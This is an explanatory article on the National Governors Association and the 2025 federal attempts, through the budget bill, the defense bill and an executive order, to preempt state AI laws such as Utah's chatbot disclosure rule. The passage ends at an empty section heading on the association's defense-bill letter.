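# The National Governors Association and federal preemption of state AI laws

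## Preemption, the governors' association and the case for states as policy laboratories

In 2025 the US Congress twice considered barring states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws, and both attempts failed. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill, and in December Congress passed the annual defense bill without a similar provision. That same month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and experts expected it to be challenged in court, as Route Fifty reported in *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026).

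Many governors fought the federal bans on state AI laws, mostly in their own names. The National Governors Association (NGA), the bipartisan body of US state and territorial governors, published principles on AI regulation in November 2026. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, the principles call for a federal framework for national risks and leave the protection of consumers, workers and children to the states.

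### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) sort the Supreme Court's cases into two groups. In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it overrides certain state laws. In implied preemption, courts infer Congress's intent to override state law from the statute's structure and purpose. They may find federal rules so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law, as the Court held for nuclear safety. Or they may find a conflict, because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

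Congress can also add a savings clause, a provision that shields some state laws from preemption. The Court has at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, so drafters who want to preempt state AI laws have good reason to say so explicitly.

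In this dispute, a moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years. It is express preemption with no federal rule to replace those laws.

Utah Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, signed an AI disclosure law in March 2025, and it took effect on May 7 (Rosenkoetter, 2025, *Utah Enacts Law Requiring Generative Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*). Under the Utah Code's chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses a chatbot in a consumer transaction must tell a customer so if the customer clearly asks. The duty is stricter for members of licensed occupations. For example, a therapist whose clients receive mental health advice from an AI must disclose this without being asked, before a written exchange begins or at the start of a spoken one. A business is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout.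 For violations, the state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 each or go to court.

If Congress passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, Utah's disclosure law would stay on the books, but the state could not collect fines under it. If a customer in Salt Lake City asked a company's chatbot whether it was human and it said yes, the company would face no penalty under that law, and no federal disclosure requirement would replace it. The wording of the moratorium would determine whether Utah could still penalize the company under its ordinary consumer fraud laws.

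If Congress instead required every commercial chatbot to identify itself at the start of a conversation, and expressly preempted state disclosure rules, Utah would again lose its law. Its residents would still learn that they are dealing with a machine, and sooner than Utah's rule for ordinary sales requires. A savings clause for licensed occupations would let the state keep the therapist's duty as well. Without a preemption clause, the whole Utah law would probably survive, since a company can easily obey both laws. If Congress preempted Utah's law with a weaker rule, residents would lose some protection despite the federal standard.

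Actual proposals are harder to apply than these invented ones. Under a later White House draft framework, which the National Law Review summarized, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set one national standard. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Utah's rule is hard to classify under that framework because it is meant to protect consumers but applies only to AI.

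### The National Governors Association

The National Governors Association (NGA) dates from 1908, when governors who had met with President Theodore Roosevelt about conservation decided to organize. It has 55 members, lobbies for them in Washington, and runs a research center that helps states borrow policies from one another. According to the NGA's *A Governor’s Guide to NGA* (2013), the governors elect a nine-member executive committee each summer. The chair alternates every year between the two major parties. The vice chair comes from the other party and automatically takes over when the chair's term ends. The chair's party gets four of the nine seats.

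| Term | Chair | Vice chair |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 to July 2025 | Jared Polis, Colorado (Democrat) | Kevin Stitt, Oklahoma (Republican) |
| July 2025 to August 1, 2026 | Kevin Stitt, Oklahoma (Republican) | Wes Moore, Maryland (Democrat) |
| From August 1, 2026 | Wes Moore, Maryland (Democrat) | Mike Braun, Indiana (Republican) |

Under the 2013 guide, a proposed formal policy goes to all governors at least 15 days before a meeting. A majority of the responsible committee must approve it, and then two-thirds of the governors present must vote for it. If all 55 attended, it would need 37 votes, and 19 governors could block it. A proposal that comes in late or without the committee's backing needs three-fourths. For fast-moving legislation, the executive committee or a standing committee can adopt an interim policy, which the governors review at their next meeting.

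Some of this structure has changed. The National Governors Association (2025) now lists three task forces instead of the five standing committees in the guide. A council led by two Democratic and two Republican governors developed the principles of November 2026, according to the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

The association issues public statements only when governors agree, a stricter practice than requiring two-thirds support. In July 2025, some Democratic governors were complaining that it had responded too weakly to the Trump administration. The Washington Examiner's *Democratic governors’ unity fractured over how to approach Trump administration* quotes the reply of its communications director, Eric Wohlschlegel, about such statements: "when governors don't agree, we simply don't issue one". He said this was how the association remained a bipartisan convener.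 The practice has strained relations with some governors. Tim Walz of Minnesota and Laura Kelly of Kansas skipped that summer's meeting, and Gavin Newsom of California and JB Pritzker of Illinois later threatened to leave over the deployment of National Guard troops, as the magazine Governing reported.

AI was on the governors' agenda before Congress took up preemption. At the National Governors Association's (NGA) 2024 winter meeting, held while Cox was chair, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen discussed regulation with North Dakota's governor, Doug Burgum. The NGA's *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities* reports that his main distinction was between regulating the technology itself, such as who may buy chips or write certain software, and regulating its uses. Andreessen preferred regulating uses, and pointed out that bank robbery and medical fraud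 are already illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. The NGA observed at the time that states were taking the lead because there were no overarching federal rules.

By 2025 the members disagreed, though not along party lines, about whether states should keep that lead. Polis, a Democrat and then the NGA's chair, was "supportive of pre-empting state law for several years", his spokeswoman told KUNC for *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the ban. The NGA itself appears not to have sent Congress a letter on the question that year. Its practice on statements would explain that, although no direct evidence shows that the governors tried and failed to agree on a text.

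### States as laboratories

The best-known argument for leaving states free to legislate comes from the US Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma declared the manufacture and sale of ice a public business and required a license, which a state commission could refuse where existing plants already met the need. The New State Ice Company, which had a license, sued a competitor named Liebmann to stop him from selling ice in Oklahoma City without one. The majority sided with Liebmann, holding that the state could not close an ordinary trade to newcomers in this way.

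The encyclopedia entry *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent, in which he called it a happy feature of the federal system that one courageous state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

Brandeis was writing about judges who strike down state laws in the name of economic freedom. The case did not involve preemption, and nothing in it limits which state laws Congress may displace. Opponents of an AI moratorium who cite Brandeis are therefore arguing about how Congress should use its power to preempt.

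The case for states as policy laboratories is roughly that nobody yet knows which AI rules protect people at a reasonable cost. If many legislatures try different rules, others can copy what works, and a bad rule does damage in only one state until that state repeals it. About 80 House Democrats made this case in a letter dated November 26, 2025 (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They added that states are closest to the people already harmed by deepfakes, scams and biased automated systems. NASCIO, the association of the states' chief information officers, also described states as laboratories in arguing against the executive order. Braun used the same comparison when he became the NGA's vice chair, though he was speaking of state policy in general (National Governors Association, *NGA Announces New Executive Committee, Commemorates the Power of Service*, 2026).

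The House members' examples included Utah, which passed its first AI disclosure law in 2024 and extended its rules to mental health chatbots a year later. They took this as proof that states can adapt quickly, and the legislature amended the disclosure chapter again in 2026, which supports their point. It is less clear that anyone is learning from the experiment. The House members cited no measurement of how Utah's disclosures affected consumers, and without results other states can copy little more than the law's wording.

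### The patchwork argument

Unlike ice from an Oklahoma plant, which did not travel far, an AI product can reach customers in every state on the day it goes online. The case for preemption starts from this difference. More than 40 organizations, including technology trade groups and free-market think tanks, made that case to Congress in the Americans for Prosperity letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026).

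The signers' most concrete complaint is the cost of compliance. A company with one chatbot and customers nationwide has to work out, state by state, whether the law covers its product, what it must disclose, and when. Utah's rule is light, but the next state may define AI differently or require the notice in another form. Much of that legal work costs a firm of ten people about as much as a firm of ten thousand. The signers expected large companies to absorb the cost and startups to struggle, which would reduce competition and raise prices.

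They also warned of a disadvantage against "global competitors", which for many supporters of preemption means China above all. These supporters argue that duplicate compliance diverts money and engineers from a race that the United States could lose.

The strongest objection to the laboratories argument is that a state's law can have effects beyond its borders. A company that finds fifty versions of its product too expensive will build one, designed for the strictest large state. The signers wrote that a few states could in this way set "de facto national standards". A user in Ohio would then live under rules from a California legislature that Ohioans cannot elect, and Brandeis's condition that the rest of the country run no risk would fail. The experiment would also suffer, because if companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, states without that rule no longer show what happens in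 its absence.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a broad law in 2024 on AI in decisions about hiring, banking, education and health care, but he still wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* predicted that other legislatures would copy the Colorado law, leading to a patchwork of conflicting policies.

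### The states' replies

Many defenders of state laws would accept a national standard. Their main complaint is that Congress was proposing to remove the state rules before it had written any of its own. NASCIO (2025) wrote to Congress during the defense bill debate that preempting the states "before a federal framework is even in place" would endanger safety and privacy. In *US House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who works on AI bills, told the Kiowa County Press that as a regulatory lawyer she would favor a federal approach, but that states were acting because Congress had not.

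Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser went further in conceding the value of uniformity. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he opposed a blanket moratorium, which would override state AI laws regardless of the harm each addresses, and asked for a principled federal framework instead. He also recalled saying in 2019 that the best solution would be a comprehensive federal privacy law that state attorneys general could help enforce.

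A second reply is that the patchwork is less varied than the number of bills suggests. The groups behind the January 2026 letter counted hundreds of bills that states had introduced, but a bill costs a company little until it becomes law. Legislatures also borrow from each other. R Street's prediction of copycat laws also supports this reply, because a company that has complied with one law has done much of the work needed to comply with its copies. But this evidence is thin. R Street also found that state measures vary, and small differences in definitions create work for compliance lawyers. A count of how much the enacted laws overlap would help settle the matter, but neither side's letter includes one.

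The House members rejected the premise that state AI rules make American companies less competitive. They argued that clear rules give people the confidence to use AI, and that public distrust would hurt American companies more than disclosure requirements do. They gave no figures to support this, nor did advocates of preemption give any for the cost of compliance.

The objection about reach is harder to answer, but Andreessen's distinction between a technology and its uses narrows it. Utah's rule governs a use. A chatbot can identify itself to a customer in Utah and behave differently in Nevada, so the experiment can stay mostly inside the state. A law on how companies build or test their models would reach further, because a developer cannot test a model for California alone. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a California bill of this kind, which would have required safety testing of costly models.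 In the fall of 2025 California did enact a law on transparency and safety at the largest AI companies. The House members praised it in their November letter, partly because it might fit into a later federal framework, and quoted OpenAI's approval of it as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". This argument defends California as a stand-in for Congress rather than as the contained experiment Brandeis described.

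Supporters of preemption propose a time limit to answer the complaint that it would block state laws before a federal law exists. The states would stand aside for a few years while Congress writes a lasting law, and existing general laws would continue to apply. But Congress might not use the time. Adkins and colleagues quote the legal scholar Roderick Hills, who defends state regulation by arguing that it makes Congress "a more honest and democratically accountable regulator". If Hills is right, a moratorium would weaken the pressure on Congress to write that law. Companies that dislike differing state rules have a strong reason to ask Congress for a national law, and a moratorium would give them most of the relief they want without one.

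## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans put the first moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. The bill therefore needed no Democratic votes, but the moratorium would have to qualify as a budget measure.

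### The House text

The ban first appeared as section 43201(c) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated May 11. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. Subsection (c) barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision.

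Read literally, the moratorium's exceptions were narrow, because the drafters joined the conditions with "and", so a state law had to meet all of them. The first condition was that the law's main purpose and effect be to help bring AI into use, for example by removing legal obstacles or simplifying permits. The second was that it put no special requirements on AI, and the third dealt with fees. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first condition, since no legislature passes one in order to help AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that states would stay free to apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He may have been right, because a general fraud law arguably does not regulate AI and so would not need an exception, but the courts would have had to settle the question.

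Early on May 14, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the part of the bill containing the moratorium by 29 votes to 24. It rejected three Democratic amendments to that part, each by 24 to 29 (*Full Committee Markup*, 2025). Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that month to oppose the ban. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), they argued that it would eliminate state protections with no federal scheme to replace them.

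House Republicans then made two changes. The version in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) covers only AI "entered into interstate commerce", which excludes very little, and exempts any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would preserve enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The criminal exception would not have protected Utah's chatbot disclosure law, which the state enforces through civil fines. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the whole moratorium, but the Rules Committee blocked the attempt. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

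### A condition on broadband money

In the Senate, the moratorium was subject to the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to their policy goal, as Inside Global Tech explained. Any senator could have challenged the House's ban under the rule. If the presiding officer upheld the challenge, supporters would have needed 60 votes to overturn the ruling, and Republicans held 53 seats.

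Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to get around this by attaching the moratorium to federal money. His June 5 draft added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which helps states extend high-speed internet. States could qualify for the money only if they paused their AI regulations, Roll Call (2025) reported. The moratorium, now described as a "temporary pause", would still last ten years. On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive.

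The main dispute soon became how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. An even split of the $500 million would give each of the fifty states $10 million, which many governors could have turned down. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the draft put the entire $42.45 billion BEAD program at risk.

Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* uses Utah as an example. The federal government had already committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet committed that money to the companies that would build the networks. The draft barred states from committing any funds under the broadband statute until they certified that they would pause their AI laws. It also let the federal agency in charge take back a state's existing allocation and reissue it with the new condition. Utah's $317 million could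 therefore be frozen even if the state refused its share of the new $500 million.

Cruz denied this. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* describes an "optional" program that would not affect a participating state's technology-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely agree with Cantwell's reading of the text on funding.

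News From The States reported that the parliamentarian ruled on Friday, June 27, that a narrower version could remain. The Center for American Progress (2025) wrote that by that day senators had reportedly limited the pause to the new money. But Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cantwell and Cruz were still arguing about the full $42.45 billion on June 30.

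### The letter from seventeen Republican governors

Also on June 27, seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill at the beginning and end, and endorsed the president's "vision of American AI dominance". This let them oppose one item without seeming to break with Trump, and gave Republican senators a way to do the same.

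The governors cited state laws that few senators would want to attack. Arkansas had set basic copyright rules for generative AI, protected people against the use of their likeness without consent, and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people. Sanders had signed all three laws that year, according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. The governors also cited Utah's disclosure law, but not Colorado's much broader law, which worried companies more. They responded to the argument that state rules would help China by saying that the country should not give up its people's health and safety to win the competition.

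They also complained that Congress was "burying" the measure in a large bill "without a thoughtful public debate". The record mostly supports their complaint. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation, but only the day before the floor vote, and the IAPP observed that the bill's tax and spending provisions drew far more attention. In the Senate, Democrats on the Commerce Committee were still asking on June 11 for a session to debate and amend their part of the bill, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

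The governors' broadest claim, that the provision would take away every state's right to regulate AI "in any way", was an overstatement. Under the Senate text, a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up federal money. A state that took the money could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws that helped companies deploy AI. The claim was closer to describing the House version, which was an outright ban, but that version exempted criminal penalties, so Arkansas could probably have kept prosecuting people for AI-generated child abuse images.

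For laws specifically about AI, the governors were nearly right. If Cantwell read the draft correctly, a state that kept its disclosure or likeness rules risked losing its entire broadband allocation, which few governors could have afforded. If Cruz read it correctly, states had a real choice, and the letter was wrong about the draft's effect.

The governors closed by asking Congress to let states be the "laboratories of democracy" they were meant to be. Like the House Democrats who made the same appeal that November, they cited state laws but did not give any results from those laws.

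Ten Republican state governors did not sign: those of Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio, Texas, Vermont, Virginia and West Virginia. Not signing does not show that they supported the moratorium. Texas had recently enacted its own AI law, which Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025) listed among those the pause could have affected. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, became the NGA's vice chair a year later.

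### The NGA and its two leaders

The letter was not an NGA document. The Republican Governors Association, a party organization, publicized it.

The NGA also did not join the main protest by associations of state and local officials. On June 26, NASCIO (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress with the National Association of Counties, the Council of State Governments, the US Conference of Mayors, the International City/County Management Association and the National League of Cities. The six groups argued that tying federal funds to the moratorium would especially punish rural and underserved places. They also went further than the Republican governors by asking Congress to reject any future attempt to preempt state and local AI policy. The NGA does sign joint letters with some of these groups. It wrote to the same four congressional leaders about food aid with the associations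 of counties, cities and city managers (National Governors Association, *NGA Joins Coalition Letter Outlining SNAP Recommendations*).

No NGA letter or statement to Congress on the moratorium has surfaced from May, June or July 2025, although one may exist. The association did write to Congress about other subjects. On July 26, for example, one of its task forces sent Senate appropriators its priorities for economic development, according to the NGA's news listings.

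Jared Polis, who chaired the NGA until late July, wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws for several years while it wrote a national consumer protection policy. His office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that differing state rules burdened companies and would leave consumers worse off overall.

Polis had held this view for at least a year. When he signed Colorado's AI law in 2024, he wrote that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers from AI discrimination. In May 2025, Colorado legislators shelved a bill that would have delayed the law until 2027 and exempted small businesses. A federal moratorium would have given those businesses relief from the law.

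The Reason Foundation supported Polis's concern with one of the few available figures on compliance costs. Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, had estimated that a similar California rule would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. The patchwork argument depends on how much a second or a tenth law would add, but the estimate covers only one.

Section 43201(c) did not require Congress to write the national policy that Polis wanted, and his office's statement did not endorse the moratorium's full ten-year length.

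Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, then the NGA's vice chair, signed the Republican governors' letter. He became chair on July 26, after the Senate had voted. The association's two leaders therefore disagreed while the Senate was deciding, but no source gives this as the reason for the NGA's silence.

### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had doubted the moratorium since at least May, when she said at a hearing that Congress could not ask for one before it had passed a national law, the IAPP reported. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect artists against AI imitations of their voices and images.

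On Sunday, June 29, she nevertheless reached a compromise with Cruz. It cut the pause to five years and listed several kinds of law that states could keep enforcing.

| Version | Length | What a state faced | State laws exempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 14 | 10 years | Could not enforce its AI laws | Laws that help AI into use, under several conditions |
| House bill, May 22 | 10 years | Could not enforce its AI laws | The same, plus provisions with criminal penalties |
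| Senate drafts, June | 10 years | Loss of a share of $500 million (Cruz) or of all its BEAD money (Cantwell) | Generally applicable laws and laws that help AI into use |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | The same dispute over money | Laws on child safety, likeness, deceptive practices and similar subjects, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

The condition at the end of the last row undid much of what Blackburn had won. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) noted that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court could easily call that disproportionate, and the exemption would then fail to protect the law Blackburn had negotiated to protect. Earlier Senate drafts had also exempted generally applicable laws outright, but under the new condition a state's data protection or facial recognition law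 would have to pass the burden test too. Arnold and Bullock expected a lot of litigation, because companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its law.

Cantwell also criticized the same wording, arguing in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that states and parents would have to prove that a child safety law was not an undue burden on a technology company.

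Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, according to the IAPP. She told the Senate that states had passed laws on online privacy and AI, while Congress had repeatedly failed to do so.

### The vote and what decided it

Blackburn then offered an amendment with Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican Susan Collins of Maine to strip the provision. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 later that day, the House accepted it 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy.

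The 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate how little support it had. Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, and he said that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed in the deal, according to PBS. He had an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that a few people determined the outcome. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strip the provision, four Republicans were enough to give them a majority.

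The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

Axios (2025) attributed the moratorium's defeat to the breadth of the opposition, which included governors, legislators and attorneys general of both parties, conservative commentators, religious organizations, unions and child safety groups. It also judged that Cruz's link to broadband grants had "backfired". The link had got the moratorium past the Byrd rule, but it gave rural states a second reason to object. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed the collapse of support within the majority party, naming Republican governors and the House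 Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative representatives. House Republicans mattered because the bill had to return to the House, which had first passed it by one vote.

The best evidence for the governors' influence comes from Blackburn. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her as saying that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect "our governors, our state legislators, our attorney generals" and House members who were worried. Bill Lee, the governor of her state, Tennessee, had signed the letter.

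The timing weakens the case that the letter was decisive. Blackburn had objected to the moratorium a month before the letter, and two days after it she accepted a compromise that the signers had not asked for. The change between Sunday and Monday was that many groups reacted at once to the compromise's wording. No senator has said on record that the governors' letter changed their vote.

Republican involvement made the opposition hard to dismiss as partisan. Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. PBS noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also fought the measure. Sanders called the defeat "a monumental win for Republican Governors", though she credited Blackburn with leading the effort, according to the Nashville public radio station WPLN.

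In a law journal article on section 43201(c), Hung (2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the attempt to impose a decade-long moratorium but sees continuing pressure to centralize authority over AI. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working for preemption.

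## The defense bill and the executive order, November and December 2025

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told Punchbowl News that the House was "looking at" the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress passes every year, as a new vehicle for the ban on state AI laws.

### Why House leaders chose the NDAA

Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to the NDAA because few colleagues want to vote against a defense bill. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). The House and Senate had each passed a version without preemption, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*,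 but negotiators were still merging the two. If they added a ban at that stage, members would have to accept it or reject the whole defense bill.

Using the NDAA also meant that supporters no longer had to present the ban as a budget measure to satisfy the Byrd rule, but they could no longer pass it with a simple majority. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and with 53 Republicans in the chamber, at least seven members of the Democratic caucus would have had to agree. Lima-Strong (2025), in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, therefore expected a narrower version than the one that had failed in July.

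Scalise and his allies did not release the language during the debate. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the provision would have stopped state efforts to hold companies accountable for harm from their AI products, and some proposals would have replaced those efforts with a narrow set of federal standards. In a letter, the state chief information officers' association (NASCIO) objected to preemption "purportedly being advanced in the name of online safety for children", so some version may have paired preemption with federal child-safety rules. NASCIO responded that 45 states already made AI-generated child sexual abuse material a crime.

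A version with federal standards would have weakened the states' main complaint, that Congress was removing their laws without replacing them. The text stayed private, so most opponents argued against a moratorium in general, and nobody can now check how well their objections fit the actual proposal.

### Three weeks of negotiation

President Trump endorsed the plan on November 18. He called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes and said it could still protect children, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). He urged Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". White House adviser David Sacks led the effort with Scalise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that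 would override state rules.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had already called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts urged their Democratic colleagues to vote against the entire defense bill if it contained a moratorium, MeriTalk reported.

On November 24, more than 280 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to leave preemption out of the bill. The number of signers later passed 290, according to MacKenzie in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The legislators called the states "laboratories of democracy" and argued that a freeze would end policy experiments just when the technology was changing fastest. They also thought state and local governments might respond to new problems sooner than Congress or federal agencies.

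State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). MeriTalk cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of about 100 AI laws enacted that year, in 38 states, so roughly one bill in ten became law. The patchwork of state laws is therefore far smaller than supporters of preemption suggested when they counted bills, but a company selling nationwide would still have to read about 100 new laws to learn which applied to it.

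The next day, 36 attorneys general sent their own letter. The National Association of Attorneys General listed signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They included the attorney general of Louisiana, the home state of Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson, and those of Indiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio and Vermont, whose Republican governors had not signed the governors' letter in June. The attorneys general warned of "disastrous consequences" if Congress rushed to block state laws without national standards, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI*. They had a stake in the outcome, since they enforce many of these laws and would have lost that power.

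By December 1 the provision was at risk of being left out of the defense bill. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that congressional leaders would not let the dispute block the bill. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said the same day that nobody had yet raised the proposal at the leadership level (S&P Global, 2025). On December 2 Scalise conceded that the NDAA "wasn't the best place" for the provision and said he was looking for another.

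Negotiators released the final text of the defense bill on December 7 without a provision preempting state AI laws. The House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

### Why negotiators left it out

Insurance Journal reported resistance from members of the defense committees in both chambers, who had little reason to risk their bill for a technology measure. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was looking for wording that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in".

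Republicans were still divided. In October, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had called it "crazy" to override states that protected children from exploitation and deepfake pornography. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) reported that Mike Rounds of South Dakota wanted state laws to stand at least until a national standard existed. Rounds also thought Congress could borrow some of the states' ideas for that standard, a version of the argument that states are laboratories for policy.

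It is harder to say how much the Democratic threat mattered. The final bill got 17 more votes than the 60 it needed, so at least 18 supporting senators would have had to switch sides to stop it. Democrats could have supplied those votes, but only if many were willing to be seen blocking a defense bill. Neither chamber voted on the preemption provision itself, so there is no count like the 99 to 1 vote in July.

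### What the governors did

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, came out against the plan on November 18, hours before Trump endorsed it. He had not signed the Republican governors' letter in June. DeSantis called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from dealing with censorship, apps that prey on children, stolen intellectual property and data centers' demands for power and water. He held that people have a right to direct a technology this important through self-government. That argument would apply even if every state chose the same rules and had nothing to learn from the others.

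Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had led the June letter, objected again. The evidence for her part in the November dispute comes from Spiegelstuff (2025), a blog that lists her with DeSantis among the plan's Republican critics but mistakenly calls her governor of Alabama. *Does Swarm of Lobbyists at Governors Summit Help Explain Democrats' Silence* (2025), a Common Dreams article relaying a report by the news site Sludge, names Sanders, DeSantis and Utah's Spencer Cox as the Republican governors who kept up their opposition that fall.

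Tony Evers, the Democratic governor of Wisconsin, wrote to Trump on December 11, the day Trump signed the order. Evers (2025) was responding to a draft leaked in November. He described three state laws passed with support from both parties. One requires political campaigns to disclose AI-generated content in their ads, another extends the ban on child pornography to AI-generated images, and the third, which he had signed in October, bans deepfakes made to coerce or harass someone. Evers warned that overriding such laws would "let predators off the hook".

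That warning overstated what the order could do by itself, since Wisconsin's criminal laws would stay in force unless a court struck them down or the state gave them up. But Evers was right that the draft threatened federal funds and contained no exemption for child safety. Trump's final version added a child safety exemption, but it applied only to the legislation that the White House was to propose to Congress.

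Most other Democratic governors were quiet, which Sludge linked to lobbying. OpenAI and Meta had sent lobbyists to the Democratic Governors Association's annual meeting in Phoenix shortly before Trump signed the order. Gavin Newsom of California, Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, Andy Beshear of Kentucky and Wes Moore of Maryland reportedly met with the lobbyists.

The meetings show that the companies had access, but not that this access changed what any governor said. Sludge published its report on December 12, one day after the signing, which is early to draw conclusions from a lack of response. Common Dreams quotes no reply from the governors.

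### The NGA's letter on the defense bill

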